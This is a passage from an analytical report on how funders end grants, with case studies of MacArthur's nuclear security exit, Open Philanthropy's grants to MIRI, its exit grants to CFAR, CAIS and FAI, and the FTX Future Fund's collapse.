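Much of the money went to new priorities rather than to helping existing grantees survive. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers nearly $26 million of it. Half of this, $12.8 million, went to ten anchor organizations as flexible support while they looked for other funders. The first six announced were to share $9.6 million, as Yue (2022) reported for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which was one of the six. The other half of the $26 million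 went to the new priorities: $5.5 million for bringing more diverse people into the field, $4.3 million for research that challenged deterrence theory, and $3.1 million for work on nuclear power and climate change.

MacArthur had funded 88 organizations under the Big Bet, so most were not among the ten. Chang and colleagues wrote that they had also tried to provide transitional funding for the older work, but they didn't say how much or to whom. A grantee outside the ten may have had much less transitional support than the $30 million figure suggests.

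Spending final money on new work is defensible if the work outlasts the funder, but two of the new priorities had an obvious problem. The evaluators thought two years was a short time to produce much rigorous research on deterrence. A few grantees also told them that women and people of color who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur was paying to recruit people into a field that was about to lose its largest remaining foundation. More general support for their employers might have done more to keep them there.

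### How grantees reacted

Grantees objected more to the decision than to how MacArthur carried it out. Rachel Bronson, who then led the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said she was grateful for three years to prepare, but told Inside Philanthropy that the exit "will prove and is proving disruptive". Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association argued that people had been trying to end the production of weapons material since the 1960s, so it could be unrealistic to expect a breakthrough within five or ten years. His criticism of the original goal is fair, since MacArthur chose the deadline itself and then left partly because its grantees were unlikely to meet it.

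Others objected to the timing. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, the arms control analyst Michael Krepon pointed to worsening US relations with Russia and China. MacArthur did not reverse its decision, even when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a year after the email to grantees.

The praise for MacArthur's conduct deserves some caution, because people who hope for another grant have a reason to be polite about how the last one ended. Tierney said his group was keeping its channels open in case the foundation reconsidered, and Palfrey said he was confident that MacArthur would return to the peace and security field with a different approach.

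The size of the loss varied. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, a fundraising appeal, put MacArthur's funding, all of it general support, at $400,000 of a $1.6 million annual budget. Losing a quarter of its budget would be painful for an organization with a staff of about a dozen, but plausibly survivable. Tierney described his center as stable and said it would adjust.

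### The field afterwards

In mid-2022 the shortfall looked manageable because Longview Philanthropy, which also advises AI safety donors, had announced that it expected to give about $10 million a year to nuclear security. Toma subtracted this from MacArthur's $15 million and estimated a gap of roughly $5 million a year after 2023. The gap would be closer to $8 million if MacArthur's average was really $18 million. Both figures depend on Longview giving what it expected to and on the other funders staying. The Hewlett Foundation had already left. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) records that the foundation's program made its last grants in 2014 and had begun without a set end date.

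A new funder's money also may not reach the groups that lost the old funder's. Toma found that MacArthur had supported some organizations that had few other major funders. She predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" even though the funding gap she calculated was modest.

Toma nevertheless thought some organizations might do well to merge or close. She wrote that a funder can keep a grantee on "philanthropic life-support" for years by being its only source of money but never giving it enough to do its work properly. She had closed an organization herself. Two disarmament groups, Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, were about to merge when she wrote, but she didn't attribute the merger to MacArthur.

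The best later evidence comes from the second evaluation, for which ORS Impact conducted 62 interviews between December 2022 and July 2024. All ten anchor organizations had taken steps to raise money, and nearly half had found some replacement funding. One grantee had used its general support to win matching money from an individual donor, according to Chang and colleagues. But most of the ten still worried about sustaining their current work. A couple described a crisis in their organization or the whole field, and a couple felt confident.

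The evaluators rated this "good progress", the top grade on their scale. That seems generous, since more than half of the ten had found no replacement funding after up to three years of looking. MacArthur also considered these groups the most important to the field, so they were probably better placed to attract donors than the dozens it had left out. The published summary doesn't count closures or layoffs, or compare the ten with other former grantees, so it can't show how many organizations shrank or how much the final grants helped.

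The Carnegie Corporation of New York, another large foundation, remained one of the main funders of nuclear security, and the Skoll Foundation told Inside Philanthropy that it had no plans to change its nuclear work. But in late 2024 the evaluators still described a field with fewer resources than before, so new donors had apparently not made up for the loss. Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026) appeals for donations.

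### Where the parallel with AI safety holds

MacArthur's share of nuclear philanthropy was similar to the lower estimate of Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety money. In both fields, much of the work is research and policy advice that matters only if governments or companies act on it, so a funder can easily see good work but little progress toward its goal. Any AI safety funder that sets a deadline for an international agreement could face the same problem MacArthur did in 2020.

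The biggest difference between the two fields is that AI safety funding is growing quickly and new donors are arriving. MacArthur itself now lists "AI Opportunity" among its Big Bets, in the website menu on the page for the MacArthur Foundation's *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028* (2026), although the name doesn't suggest that safety is the main concern. A good AI safety group that loses a funder today has better prospects than a nuclear security group had in 2023.

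An AI safety group that loses a major funder may also have to replace a larger share of its income. The Arms Control Association relied on MacArthur for a quarter of its budget, while some AI safety groups get more than half of theirs from one source. In an extreme case from journalism, Pacific Standard, a magazine that relied almost entirely on one backer, closed in August 2019, nine days after its editor announced that the money was ending, according to Inside Philanthropy.

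MacArthur's grantees could also simply tell other donors that the foundation was leaving the whole field and had said in writing that it wasn't judging them. An AI safety group can't give that explanation if its funder drops it but keeps supporting similar groups.

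## Open Philanthropy and MIRI: grants that grew, stopped, and were followed by a new gift

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that spent most of its history on mathematical research into how people could build AI far smarter than themselves without causing a catastrophe. Since 2023 it has mostly worked to persuade governments and the public that nobody should build such AI yet. Open Philanthropy recommended five grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020, totaling nearly $14.8 million. The last was the largest, and no other seems to have followed. Neither Open Philanthropy nor MIRI appears to have published an explanation of why the grants stopped, whereas MacArthur's nuclear grantees had a written explanation to show other donors.

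| Award date | Amount | Period | How Open Philanthropy set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Staff judgment after a long review |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | To cover about half of MIRI's budget |
| June 2018 | $150,000 | Not stated | For a single project |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Average of a committee's votes |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Average of a committee's votes |

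The 2018 grant funded stipends and guidance for programmers who wanted to move into AI safety, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. The other four grants were for general support. The 2019 figure includes money that Open Philanthropy added that November.

### The 2016 review

Donors had long found MIRI's research hard to judge, so Open Philanthropy reviewed it in unusual depth before the first grant and published its conclusions. The review covered Agent Foundations, MIRI's main line of work, which looks for a mathematical account of how a highly capable AI system could reason reliably. MIRI submitted five recent papers and results. Four were about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check, and the other was about how a system can reason about programs like itself.

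Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their views. Only Dewey and one adviser assessed the fifth result, a method called logical induction, because MIRI hadn't written it up yet and wanted it kept confidential.

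According to Open Philanthropy, the reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one paper impressed its reviewer and opinions differed on another. The staff compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They doubted, more tentatively, that the research would do much to reduce the risk. The advisers strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems.

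MIRI and the advisers disagreed partly about how to make advanced AI safe. In its 2016 fundraising appeal, MIRI said it was pessimistic about making such systems safe without new techniques that had a stronger theoretical basis than current machine learning. On that view, research on existing systems could succeed without solving the main problem. Open Philanthropy's staff suspected instead that safety research would work best when closely tied to the latest machine learning, and they worried that MIRI had very little hands-on experience with it.

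The comparison with a graduate student is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favored newer staff, to see what an additional hire might contribute. A MIRI employee, replying to comments on the appeal, said the reviewers had also left out the only submission aimed at an academic audience. MIRI had predicted that without much more discussion, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not the research was going well. If that was right, the poor reviews don't prove much, but a donor who accepted the argument would have had little else to judge the research by. One critic in the comments thought the student comparison unfair but doubted that experts needed so much help from MIRI to see the value of its work.

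Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it mainly because of reservations about MIRI's research. Staff thought they could justify any amount from nothing up to that figure. They wanted to give something because their assessment might be wrong, because MIRI had explained the problem of aligning AI with human values years before most others took it up, and because MIRI's senior staff had put a lot of time into the review. They chose $500,000 as the figure that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI", so they evidently expected other people to draw conclusions from the amount.

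Open Philanthropy also explained what could end the funding. MIRI (2016) announced what was then its largest grant and reported a strong chance of renewal the next year. But Open Philanthropy planned a deeper reassessment after two years and wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case for the research. It would also consider good results from MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. MIRI therefore knew from the first grant that its performance would be assessed and roughly how, which is close to what the guides on responsible exits recommend.

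### A larger grant after one good review

Open Philanthropy renewed the grant after one year and raised it from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year. It attributed this largely to a very positive review of logical induction, the result MIRI hadn't written up in time for the first round. The unnamed reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

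Most of the advice Open Philanthropy received was still skeptical, but its staff were now more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Under hits-based giving, that can be enough to justify a grant. Suppose four of five advisers think a project is worthless, while the fifth gives it a 10 percent chance of being worth 100 times its cost. If the funder weights the five equally, the expected value is twice the cost, even though most of the advisers would give nothing.

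The same reasoning makes it difficult to know when to stop funding. Most of the advisers already doubted MIRI's research when the grant increased, so further disappointing papers would have given the funder little new reason to stop. A funder in that position would need to lose confidence in the one enthusiastic reviewer, or find a better use for the money.

Open Philanthropy's other reason was that it had by then recommended several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement. The critic who had commented on MIRI's appeal had bet $1,000 at even odds that the next review of MIRI's research would not be more favorable, and later conceded the bet.

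### Amounts set by averaging votes

For the 2019 grant, a committee of staff and trusted outside advisers took over deciding how much to give. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read material from a group of grantees, met to discuss it, and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals.

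Open Philanthropy hoped this would make the amounts less dependent on one person's views. It also admitted that it struggled to understand these grantees well enough to oversee them properly, given how much of their funding it provided. It added that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations had been deeper than they were. Anyone who treated the later MIRI grants as the result of another review like the one in 2016 may have made the same mistake.

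The only new reasoning in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* is that the committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Staff saw the basic pros and cons much as before. Open Philanthropy repeated this explanation almost word for word in 2020, when the grant was nearly three times as large. Committee members may have come to think more highly of MIRI, decided that it could use more money, or simply had a larger budget to divide.

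Because the grant is an average, the members also don't need to share a reason for its size. If four members propose $2 million and a fifth proposes $10 million, the grantee gets $3.6 million, which none of them proposed. The grant falls to zero only if all five propose nothing, the average falls below a minimum set by the funder, or the funder doesn't put the grantee to a vote. A gradual loss of confidence would therefore normally lead to a smaller grant first. The committee never gave MIRI a smaller grant, although nobody has said whether the members considered MIRI again after 2020.

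MIRI described the 2020 award as a two-year grant. Together with the remaining 2019 money, it provided $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60 percent of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. The first grant had covered about a quarter of a much smaller budget. In the same announcement, MIRI reported grants from two other funders totaling $400,000. That was less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy was providing each year, so ordinary grantmakers were unlikely to replace its money quickly.

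About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, who had agreed to support some of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. MIRI later added that Open Philanthropy had decided not to go ahead with the partnership and that other funders had supplied the money instead. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750, which leaves the same $1.46 million for others to pay. MIRI still received the full grant, which shows that an adviser with several donors can protect a grantee when one of them drops out.

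### What happened after 2020

Open Philanthropy did not label the 2020 award an exit grant or say that it might be the last. Neither organization appears to have announced an end to the relationship since then. MIRI (2024) thanked its donors for "the major support we received in 2020 and 2021" and wrote that it didn't know how many of the funders of its earlier research would also want to support its new work. MIRI (2025) expressed the same uncertainty. MIRI did not say in either appeal that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding it or turned down a request.

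Nobody has publicly confirmed that Open Philanthropy decided to stop funding MIRI. MIRI may not have asked for another grant, since it soon had plenty of money from other sources. From outside, the end of the grants looks like a non-renewal, but that term implies that the funder made a decision.

By its own account, MIRI began to scale back its technical research in late 2020 and 2021, reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022, and started moving into communications and governance in 2023. It had concluded that safety research, its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI was comparing the whole field's progress with what it thought survival required, whereas the 2016 reviewers had compared MIRI's papers with what other researchers might produce, so its conclusion was not a concession to them.

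MIRI made its first cuts while the 2020 grant was still paying for much of its budget, so it was not cutting because that money had run out. It is unknown whether the slowdown in research affected Open Philanthropy's plans.

The other obvious explanations also lack evidence. Open Philanthropy already had reservations about MIRI's research in 2016, but it kept recommending general support for years. In February 2022, around the time the last grant was due to run out, it closed the committee and gave its work to two new teams, but it has not connected this change with MIRI. Good Ventures' decision to stop funding several lines of work came in 2024, more than two years after the period the grant covered.

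The lack of an explanation could matter to other donors. The 2016 review still seems to be Open Philanthropy's most detailed public assessment of MIRI, and it covers research MIRI has largely stopped doing. A donor looking up MIRI's record in 2025 would have found strong criticism of the old program, then three increases in general support with less and less explanation, then nothing. Open Philanthropy had used the size of its first grant as a signal, so a donor could easily take the lack of later grants as one too.

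### How MIRI managed without the grants

Two cryptocurrency donors gave MIRI enough to replace its Open Philanthropy funding months before that funding ran out. In May 2021, MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced about $20 million in new gifts, more than all five of Open Philanthropy's grants combined. An anonymous investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15.6 million. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made an unexpected gift of $4.4 million, almost exactly one year of Open Philanthropy's recent support.

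The anonymous donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of the larger gift each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. This resembled a series of annual grants with the largest payment last, except that MIRI already held the money and didn't have to worry that the donor would change their mind.

MIRI also spent less, with annual expenses falling from $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, to $5.4 million in 2022. It expected to have $16 million in reserve at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years, and it canceled a planned fundraiser. Good investment returns had helped, but the two gifts from 2021 were worth more than the whole reserve. Without those gifts or a replacement for them, the same spending would have left MIRI with little or nothing by then.

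MIRI's finances worsened in 2025. It spent about $7.1 million, partly on promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of its leaders, and expected its reserves to fall to $10 million. If the two reserve figures are comparable, MIRI would have taken in only about $1 million in donations and investment gains that year. At its planned 2026 spending of $8 million, the reserves would last 15 months.

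In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million to bring its reserves back to two years of spending. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million, and MIRI would receive that money only if other donors gave the same amount.

About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, which secured the whole match and brought the total to $3.4 million, or 57 percent of the target. Over 70 percent of the donors' money arrived on or after December 25. MIRI attributed this to people who wanted to secure the match, although many donors give at the end of the year anyway. It also noted that cryptocurrency prices had been falling, which may have kept some of its usual supporters from giving.

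MIRI called this the best fundraiser in its history, but the total would pay for only about five months of its planned 2026 budget, so it still needed large donors. Individual donations had roughly tripled since its 2016 fundraiser, when 251 donors gave $589,000, but its annual spending had quadrupled. More than half of the 2025 donors were new, which was encouraging after MIRI's change of strategy, but they gave only 38 percent of the money from individuals.

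### The $10 million gift in 2026

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete its fundraiser, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) describes both gifts. Moskovitz's gift was larger than any grant Open Philanthropy had recommended for MIRI. MIRI wrote that the new money had roughly tripled its reserves. With everything it raised added to the $10 million it had expected to hold, MIRI would have about $26 million before any spending in 2026, enough for a little over three years at the planned rate.

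MIRI named only Moskovitz and did not explain how he had made the gift. He could have used his own money, Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund, which is a charitable account that pays out when the donor recommends a grant. Forbes India reported that he and Cari Tuna have money in such funds. Coefficient Giving may have advised him, but MIRI did not thank it alongside Moskovitz, the other donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's team. In 2020, MIRI had thanked Open Philanthropy by name. The omission is weak evidence that Moskovitz acted without a formal recommendation from Coefficient Giving.

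No public statement of his reasons has turned up either. MIRI was no longer doing the same work, so it would be a mistake to treat the gift as a reversal of whatever happened after 2020. Open Philanthropy had paid mostly for mathematical research, and by 2026 MIRI was spending most of its program budget on public communication and governance. Someone could consistently have lost interest in funding the research and wanted to fund the communication and governance work.

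If Moskovitz gave the money on his own initiative, MIRI's other donors can infer that he values its current work, but they don't know whether Coefficient Giving's staff would recommend funding it.

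## Three labelled exit grants: CFAR, the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation

Open Philanthropy labelled its final grants to three groups "exit grants" on its website, whereas it never said publicly whether its 2020 grant to MIRI would be the last. The three groups were the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which does research and advocacy, and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology think tank in Washington. Open Philanthropy announced each exit in a few sentences and gave no reason. None of the three grantees appears to have published one.

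| | CFAR | CAIS | FAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of exit grant | February 2020 | October 2023 | July 2024 |
| Amount | $375,000 | $1,866,559 | $423,500 |
| Earlier support | $500,000 a year | $9.2M in general support, $1.4M for projects | One grant of $552,500 |
| Exit grant as a share of earlier support | 75% of one year | 20% of all general support | 77% of the earlier grant |
| How long it should last, according to Open Philanthropy | About a year | About a year | Not stated |
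| Permitted use | Anything | Anything | AI safety policy work |

Only CFAR's percentage compares the exit grant with a known yearly rate, because Open Philanthropy didn't publish the periods its earlier grants to CAIS and FAI were meant to cover.

### How much Open Philanthropy once explained about CFAR

In 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,035,000 over two years for CFAR and published a long account of its reasoning. It considered CFAR's management and operations "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees", but thought the workshops had already drawn talented people into AI safety. CFAR planned to spend $720,000 of the money on improving itself. To earn a renewal, CFAR was supposed to publish figures on its impact, improve its accounts and fundraising, and report regularly to its board and supporters. Open Philanthropy also listed questions to ask later, including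 how many alumni had changed their career plans because of CFAR.

Two years later, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality* that CFAR had "largely met its milestones" and recommended another $1 million over two years. They would judge this grant mainly on whether CFAR provided adequate evidence that its programs improved people's careers.

The exit notice doesn't mention that test. It describes CFAR in nearly the same words Open Philanthropy used in 2018, names Claire Zabel as the grant's investigator, and adds that the money would provide "approximately one year of operating support". CFAR's evidence on careers may have been poor, or Open Philanthropy may have found something better to fund even though the evidence was good. The 2016 account contains one other possible clue. After reviewing MIRI's research, Open Philanthropy had substantially lowered its estimate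 of how much good CFAR did by helping MIRI recruit. But it renewed CFAR's grant after that, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### What "one year of operating support" meant

CFAR announced the exit in an informal summary of its finances in December 2019, two months before the award date. It wrote that Open Philanthropy had decided not to continue general support "at this time" and was recommending a "partial exit grant".

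"Partial" is the more accurate description. CFAR expected to spend about $115,000 a month in 2020, so $375,000 would cover a little over three months. Open Philanthropy's "one year" makes sense only if it refers to the funder's own contribution, which had been a bit more than a third of the budget, and even then the grant would cover only most of a year. A donor who took the phrase literally would have thought the grant could fund all of CFAR's work for a year.

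Norris describes a practice in which the funder keeps paying the old rate for about 18 months. That would have given CFAR $750,000, but it got half that. CFAR still had about 12 months of runway, counting its cash, expected grants and money MIRI owed it, compared with its usual target of 18 months. If the expected grants included the exit grant, as seems likely, CFAR would have had about nine months of runway without it.

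### CFAR shrank, but probably not because of the exit

CFAR soon more than replaced the funding it had lost. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,207,000 in general support for CFAR from Jaan Tallinn, the largest grant in that round and about two and a half years' worth of Open Philanthropy's support. The fund's process tends to favor groups that at least one Recommender is excited about, so the grant doesn't show that most Recommenders disagreed with Open Philanthropy. But any of the six could have vetoed the round's public endorsement of the grant, and none did.

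CFAR's activity still declined. *CFAR's 2025/6 Updates and Fundraiser* (2025) says that CFAR was active from 2012 to 2020 and then "went pretty quiet until mid-2025". *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* (Kingsley, 2025) mentions a series of workshops in Czechia in autumn 2022, which were CFAR's first main workshops since the COVID lockdowns. CFAR held no more main workshops until November 2025.

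The lockdowns began within weeks of the exit grant and would have stopped CFAR's main business, residential workshops, regardless of funding. Anna Salamon, who co-founded CFAR and now runs it, also changed her mind in 2020 about what kinds of organizations could do any good. Her *What’s going on at CFAR?* (2025) criticizes the old workshops for paying most attention to guests who might work on AI safety or donate. Open Philanthropy had valued the workshops largely as a way to recruit people for AI safety, so on her account the purpose that attracted funders was also part of the problem. She doesn't mention Open Philanthropy's exit as a cause of the quiet years.

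By late 2025, CFAR had about $129,000, which Salamon expected to last four months. That implies it was spending about $32,000 a month, compared with the $115,000 a month planned for 2020, although the newer figure may be net of income from workshops and rentals. CFAR now employs its instructors very part-time, and Salamon writes that this makes it easier to consider closing, because most of them don't depend on CFAR for their living. CFAR could also sell its venue in California, which she estimates would cover a few years of expenses. Another donor gave $800,000 for the venue's down payment in 2018, and that grant has probably protected CFAR more than Open Philanthropy's exit grant did.

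Salamon says that most of CFAR's donations before 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, and that CFAR no longer asks for money on those grounds. CFAR reported on the crowdfunding site Manifund that its two main gifts in 2025 were $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor. It later missed its fundraising goal but kept planning workshops.

### A CFAR program that kept its funding

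In August 2022, two and a half years after the exit grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $700,000 over two years to CFAR for SPARC, a summer program that teaches reasoning to talented high school students. The new grant was nearly twice the size of the exit grant, and at $350,000 a year it was more than SPARC's previous $280,000.

This was not a return to funding CFAR's own work, since CFAR had explained in 2019 that SPARC was legally part of CFAR but had its own managers and raised its own money. The distinction is easy to miss on Open Philanthropy's website, which lists seven grants under CFAR's name, worth $4.3 million in total. About $1.9 million of that was for SPARC and a similar program in Europe. The exit grant is listed only as "General Support (2020)", so anyone skimming the list would see an ordinary grant followed by a larger one and might conclude that the relationship had never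 ended.

The SPARC grant narrows the possible reasons for the exit a little. According to the copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Center for Applied Rationality*, Open Philanthropy thought SPARC could encourage students to take up projects related to effective altruism and to reducing the risk of global catastrophes. It had supported CFAR's workshops for much the same reason. So at least in 2022, it still wanted to reach talented people by teaching them to reason, and its doubts were presumably about CFAR's workshops, CFAR as an organization, or adults as an audience. This is an inference from two grants that different staff may have handled.

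### CAIS: an exit after eleven months

CAIS received its first Open Philanthropy grant in November 2022, for $5,160,000 in general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety*. In February 2023 it received $1,433,000, which Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* describes as funding for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes. It received another $4,025,729 in general support in April. Open Philanthropy recommended the exit grant in October, eleven months after the first award and six months after the last.

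The exit grant therefore ended a fairly short relationship. CAIS may have hired people because of the first $10.6 million, but it had little time to become dependent the way CFAR had.

The size of the exit grant is hard to judge because it is unclear how long the two general support grants were meant to last. The exit grant was a fifth of the yearly level if they were meant to cover one year in total, 41 percent if two years, and 61 percent if three. Open Philanthropy wrote that the exit grant would provide about a year of "operational support". If that meant all of CAIS's costs, CAIS was spending only about $1.9 million a year, and the $9.2 million it had already received would have lasted nearly five years. Either CAIS had a lot of money left or, as with CFAR, the exit grant covered only part of its costs. The second explanation seems likelier, but both could be true.

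No public source explains why the funder committed more than $10 million to CAIS and then decided within the year to end its support. Its staff may have learned something about CAIS, planned the early grants as a one-time boost, or expected other donors to take over. Each reason would have different implications for a prospective donor.

CAIS and its separate advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, found other money. Longterm Wiki, which collects public grant records, lists two grants from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund: $1.6 million to the advocacy arm in 2024 (*Grant to Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Inc*) and $289,000 to CAIS in 2025 (*Grant to Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*). The larger grant went to the advocacy arm, so it doesn't directly replace general support for CAIS, and CAIS probably raised other money too. The advocacy arm was still active in 2025,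 when it sent AI policy proposals to the US government (*CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*). Neither the grants nor the proposals show whether CAIS itself grew or shrank.

### FAI: a think tank with other work to fund

FAI had received only one earlier grant from Open Philanthropy, $552,500 in June 2023 for research and advocacy on AI safety policy. The exit grant came 13 months later and was for the same work. If the earlier grant covered about a year, as the timing suggests, the exit grant equalled 77 percent of a year's funding. If the earlier grant was meant to last two years, the exit grant equalled about one and a half times a year's funding, and FAI did unusually well.

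Open Philanthropy wrote that the money would provide FAI with "operational support", but didn't say for how long. It also restricted the grant to AI safety policy, so FAI couldn't use it to run the rest of the organization. That matters less for a think tank with several programs than for a group like CAIS, because FAI could end its AI safety projects, or pay for them some other way, and continue everything else.

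The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) also had other funders. Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* records $300,000 over two years from March 2022, when FAI was called the Lincoln Network. Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* records $1.7 million over two years, given in 2025 for a project on the future of the federal government. That is $850,000 a year, about twice the exit grant, but it doesn't replace the lost AI safety money, and no obvious replacement has turned up. FAI still lists frontier AI among its main subjects, though that could include work that has little to do with safety.

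In June 2024, the month before the exit grant, Good Ventures announced that it would leave several lines of work. The timing has led to speculation about the reason for the exit. People usually place FAI to the right of center, so a reasonable guess is that it was one of the conservative groups that Good Ventures chose not to fund.

But that is only an inference. Open Philanthropy placed the exit grant in its AI risk program, which Good Ventures continued to fund, and didn't mention the June decision. Staff often need months to investigate and approve a grant, so they may have decided to stop funding FAI before June. CFAR and CAIS had received exit grants when no such announcement was pending, so Open Philanthropy also ended individual grants as part of its normal work.

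### What a short notice achieves

Labelling a grant as an exit grant prevents donors from mistaking it for an endorsement, as they could have done with the $1.87 million for CAIS. The label also makes it harder for the grantee to keep asking for renewals and for a sympathetic program officer to recommend one. Open Philanthropy gets these benefits without having to defend a criticism in public.

The notice confirms to the grantee that the money is final, but unlike MacArthur's statements about its nuclear program, it contains nothing to reassure other donors. CFAR's staff reviewed their notice before publication, but Open Philanthropy recorded no such review by CAIS or FAI. CFAR had also already told donors about the exit in its own words, alongside its accounts and a request for new funding.

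A funder that doesn't explain why it ended a grant protects a grantee whose work fell short, but hurts one that lost its money for some other reason. Suppose a funder ends ten grants, five because the work fell short and five because its own plans changed. If it explains none of them, a donor who knows the split should think each grantee equally likely to be in either group. If it explains only four of the five exits caused by its change of plans, then five of the six unexplained exits are due to work that fell short. The remaining grantee, which also lost its grant because the funder's plans changed, looks much worse than if the funder had explained nothing.

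Open Philanthropy's silence about why it stopped funding CAIS and FAI is weak evidence that it had a bad opinion of them, even though it gave a harmless reason in its exit notice for Future of Research. By the time it first funded CAIS and FAI, it was publishing little about why it started funding such groups. It introduced its first $5.16 million for CAIS in three short sentences, with no argument for the grant, and wrote only two about FAI's first grant. The silence is stronger evidence in CFAR's case, because Open Philanthropy had once published its doubts, its conditions and the test it meant to apply.

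A large donor can privately ask Open Philanthropy's staff what happened, but someone thinking of giving CFAR $500 probably can't and has to rely on the notice. Open Philanthropy could have helped such donors without revealing its reasons by stating what share of the grantee's budget the final grant would cover and whether it would consider another application. For CFAR, stating the share would have meant replacing "approximately one year of operating support" with "about a quarter of next year's budget".

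## The FTX Future Fund: support that stopped overnight

The FTX Future Fund's money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the fund collapsed when FTX did in November 2022. This wasn't an exit, because the fund did not choose to leave its grantees, but it is the most extreme case of grantees getting no notice. Many lost money the fund had promised them, and some also had to worry about money they had already received.

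### Less than nine months of grants

The FTX Future Fund launched publicly in late February 2022 and by mid-June had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). AI accounted for 76 of these but only $20 million, or 15 percent of the money. That was still a large sum for AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *New roles on my team* estimates that the organization recommended around $25 million for technical AI safety in all of 2022, although the two categories may not match exactly. By September the fund had pledged more than $160 million to over 110 nonprofits, according to Coinlive's *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried's Charitable Donations*. That total doesn't separate money paid from money only promised.

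Many of the recipients were individuals or new projects with little other money. The fund gave more than 100 outside people, called regrantors, their own grantmaking budgets, and its staff usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Of the first 262 awards, 119 were for less than $50,000, including more than 20 grants for university students, mostly to work on AI safety. The fund also gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy for Longview's own grantmaking, so some people may have depended on the fund without applying to it.

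The staff resigned on Thursday, November 10, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". They could no longer process grants and offered to answer grantees' questions only as private individuals. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

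### What a grantee faced

A grantee still waiting for a payment had to assume it wouldn't come. A grantee who had a binding agreement with one of the bankrupt companies could file a claim as an unsecured creditor, alongside many others whom FTX owed. Resolving that claim could take years, and in November 2022 nobody knew whether any money would be left to pay it. The forum user JanB had the impression that unpaid promises were "pretty common", but no count has turned up.

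Grantees that already had the money risked the bankruptcy estate asking for it back. Lawyers couldn't say quickly whether any particular grant was safe. Spending the money didn't remove the risk, since the estate could demand the same amount from the grantee's other assets. The cautious course was to stop spending it, and at least one grantee did so even though the money had arrived more than 90 days before the bankruptcy. Some people also thought it was wrong to pay salaries with money that might belong to FTX's customers. In its *Application form for grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy told applicants that it didn't know whether there would be legal barriers even to returning the money.

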